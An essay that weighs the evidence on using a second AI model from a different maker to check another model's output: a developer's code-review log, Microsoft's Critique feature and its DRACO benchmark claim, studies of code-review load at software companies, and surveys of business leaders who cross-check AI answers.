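paddo had noticed models repeating their own mistakes when he replayed real changes from a working code base. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs of one task, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol dropped the same instruction in all four of its runs, even though each run used a different reasoning setting. Changing the model doesn't always help, since one task defeated every model he tried.

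He therefore has a second model, from OpenAI, xAI or Google, review changes after Claude has reviewed them. His log for 20 September to 27 October 2026 contains 51 such reviews. In 45 of them, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. In one case, Codex and Grok independently found that the program counted a refund twice after a payment service failed to respond in time. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong.

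This result comes from one developer, who calls it "a signal, not a benchmark". The 51 reviews are far from independent. The serious bugs came from about ten changes, and a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some of the bugs may have been introduced after the first review, because the code sometimes changed before the second. The developer also ran Claude at a medium effort setting and used a small model to extract the counts from the reports.

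A more basic problem is that nobody had Claude review the same changes again. In the change that went through fifty rounds, Claude kept finding bugs in code it had already read, so another review by the same model would have found some of these bugs too. A fair comparison would have Claude and another company's model each review every change after Claude's first review, then have people or tests determine which findings are real.

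Claude also confirms the findings, which removes false alarms that would otherwise waste a round of repairs. But if Claude missed a bug because it misunderstands part of the program, it may reject the other model's correct report for the same reason. The log doesn't show how often that happened, because it records every rejected report as wrong.

### Products that combine different makers' models

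Microsoft sells a research assistant, Researcher, with a feature called Critique. A GPT model from OpenAI writes a report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews and improves the draft before the user sees it. Microsoft describes Critique on its support page as an early feature for members of its Frontier preview program.

A March announcement on Microsoft's community site (gauravanand, 2026) reports a gain of 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. TechRadar gives the score as 57.4%. The announcement also describes the result as 13.88% better than that of Perplexity's Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. If 57.4% is a 13.88% relative improvement, the Perplexity system scored 50.4%, which is 7.0 points lower.

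The 7 points therefore measure the gap between Microsoft's product and a competitor's, not what Claude's review adds to a report by GPT. Researcher might have beaten Perplexity without a second model, because the two products also search for and select sources differently. TechRadar notes that Microsoft published no comparison with a newer model such as GPT-5.4 working alone.

A useful test would compare Researcher with Critique, Researcher without it, and a version in which GPT reviews its own draft at the same cost. It should report errors separately from completeness, because DRACO's total covers accuracy, completeness and objectivity. Critique is meant to improve a report's structure and fill its gaps, so it could raise the total without correcting any false statements.

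In mathematics, a proof checker can make the choice of second model much less important. In the project on the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equilibrium, Lean's kernel determined whether the proof was valid, rather than either of the two language models. A blind spot shared by the models could have led to a failed proof and wasted work, but it could not have caused the kernel to accept a false step. Most software has no formal statement to check against, which is why code review depends so much on tests and opinions.

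### The load on human reviewers

Companies often adopt AI review because agents produce more code than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to this target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

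Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones were larger than before. Unless reviewers spent more time reviewing, each change got half as much of their attention or less. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

The rates of reverts and later bug fixes nevertheless stayed the same. This is encouraging, and roughly what we would expect if the automated reviewer had successfully taken over the work. But the human reviews may have prevented few reverts in the first place, or the damage may take longer to appear, for example if the code is slowly becoming harder to understand and maintain.

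Data from one company can't show which explanation is right. The study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and used developers whose AI use didn't change to account for general trends. That design supports their conclusion that AI raised output. The review figures have no such comparison, which would require a similar company that received the same increase in new code but had no automated reviewer. The company also placed no limits on the use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains in output as an upper bound for the industry.

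Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 2,135 GitHub repositories from AI developers and related projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady from early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. Among contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before any AI use was detectable.

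These rates count formal reviews, so a careful reading and a quick click on "approve" look the same. Some AI-written changes also show no sign of AI use, so they count as human work.

In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents also complained about newcomers who submit AI-written changes with little effort. Anyone with an agent can produce such a change in minutes, but a reviewer still has to work out whether it is any good.

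*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, with 2,590 usable responses, and interviews with 24 developers, all at one large multinational software company. Of the 322 people who answered questions about how their reviews had changed, 71% said they now focus more on matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into confirming that a change solves the right problem. Half found reviews less useful for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed.

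Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI review improved both speed and quality, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This discouraging result is the most direct survey evidence on whether a checker saves human attention.

The survey result doesn't prove that AI review fails to help. The most overloaded developers may adopt it first, and they could still report more difficulty than others even if it saves them hours every week. Or developers may use the time they save to review more code. Separating these explanations would require following the same people before and after they adopt the tool, or giving it to randomly chosen teams first. Also, only about 9% of the people invited gave usable responses, and those with strong feelings about code review were probably more likely to reply.

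Developers gave the highest helpfulness ratings to support and resources for review from their organisation, and to moving work from reviewers to authors. Newman and colleagues recommend, for example, that authors run AI review before submitting a change, as the Claude Code team already does. Mistakes caught at this stage never reach another person, and the author still remembers what the code was meant to do.

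### Managers who ask a second model

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from surveys of people's habits. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports for IT Pro on research by GWI, a company that sells survey data. She writes that UK business leaders use one AI tool to fact-check another even though they know that AI makes mistakes. Of these leaders, 81% use AI as an everyday tool, 56% have based a major decision on AI output that they later found to be false or misleading, and 84% say inaccurate output has harmed their business in at least one way.

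The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. It also describes the 26% who reported financial losses as "more than half". GWI has a commercial interest in the subject, because managers who distrust AI-generated insights may prefer to buy survey data.

Even a well-documented version of this survey couldn't show whether cross-checking works. That would require comparing the rate of bad decisions among leaders who cross-check and leaders who don't, and those who cross-check might well face riskier decisions. Respondents can also report only the mistakes they know about, so a manager whose two AI tools agreed on a false market figure may remember the check as a success.

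Databox (2026), which sells software for tracking company data, surveyed business users in June 2026. Their most common way of checking an AI's answer was to put the same question to a different AI, which 37% had done in the previous 30 days. In the same period, 23% had worked the answer out again from the original source, 15% had asked the same AI again, and 14% had done nothing to verify the output.

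Comparing two models' answers can catch most errors even when the models share some of them. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions, both are wrong on 2%, and they give the same wrong answer on half of those. Out of 100 questions, they agree on 83, and 82 of those shared answers are right. A manager who accepts the shared answers and looks up the other 17 would accept only one wrong answer. Databox therefore goes too far when it argues that a second guess isn't a check because another model has learned from the same text and makes the same kinds of error.

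But the second model's answer doesn't show which of two conflicting answers is right, so most of the benefit depends on the manager consulting a source in those 17 cases. The benefit also depends on the question having a short answer that the manager can compare. Two models' plans for entering a new market will differ anyway, and the differences won't show which plan contains a mistake.

Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a survey of 1,000 UK decision-makers in fields such as finance, healthcare and energy. Of these, 99% said they spend some time each week checking AI output. While 18% made quick sense checks, 20% redid some or all of the task by hand and 18% ignored the output altogether. If a fifth of users really do repeat the work, AI may well be slowing them down. But the survey doesn't show that AI makes work slower overall, as the headline claims, because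 it didn't measure how long the work used to take, and people's estimates of their own working time are unreliable. Showing that would require timing the same tasks with and without AI.
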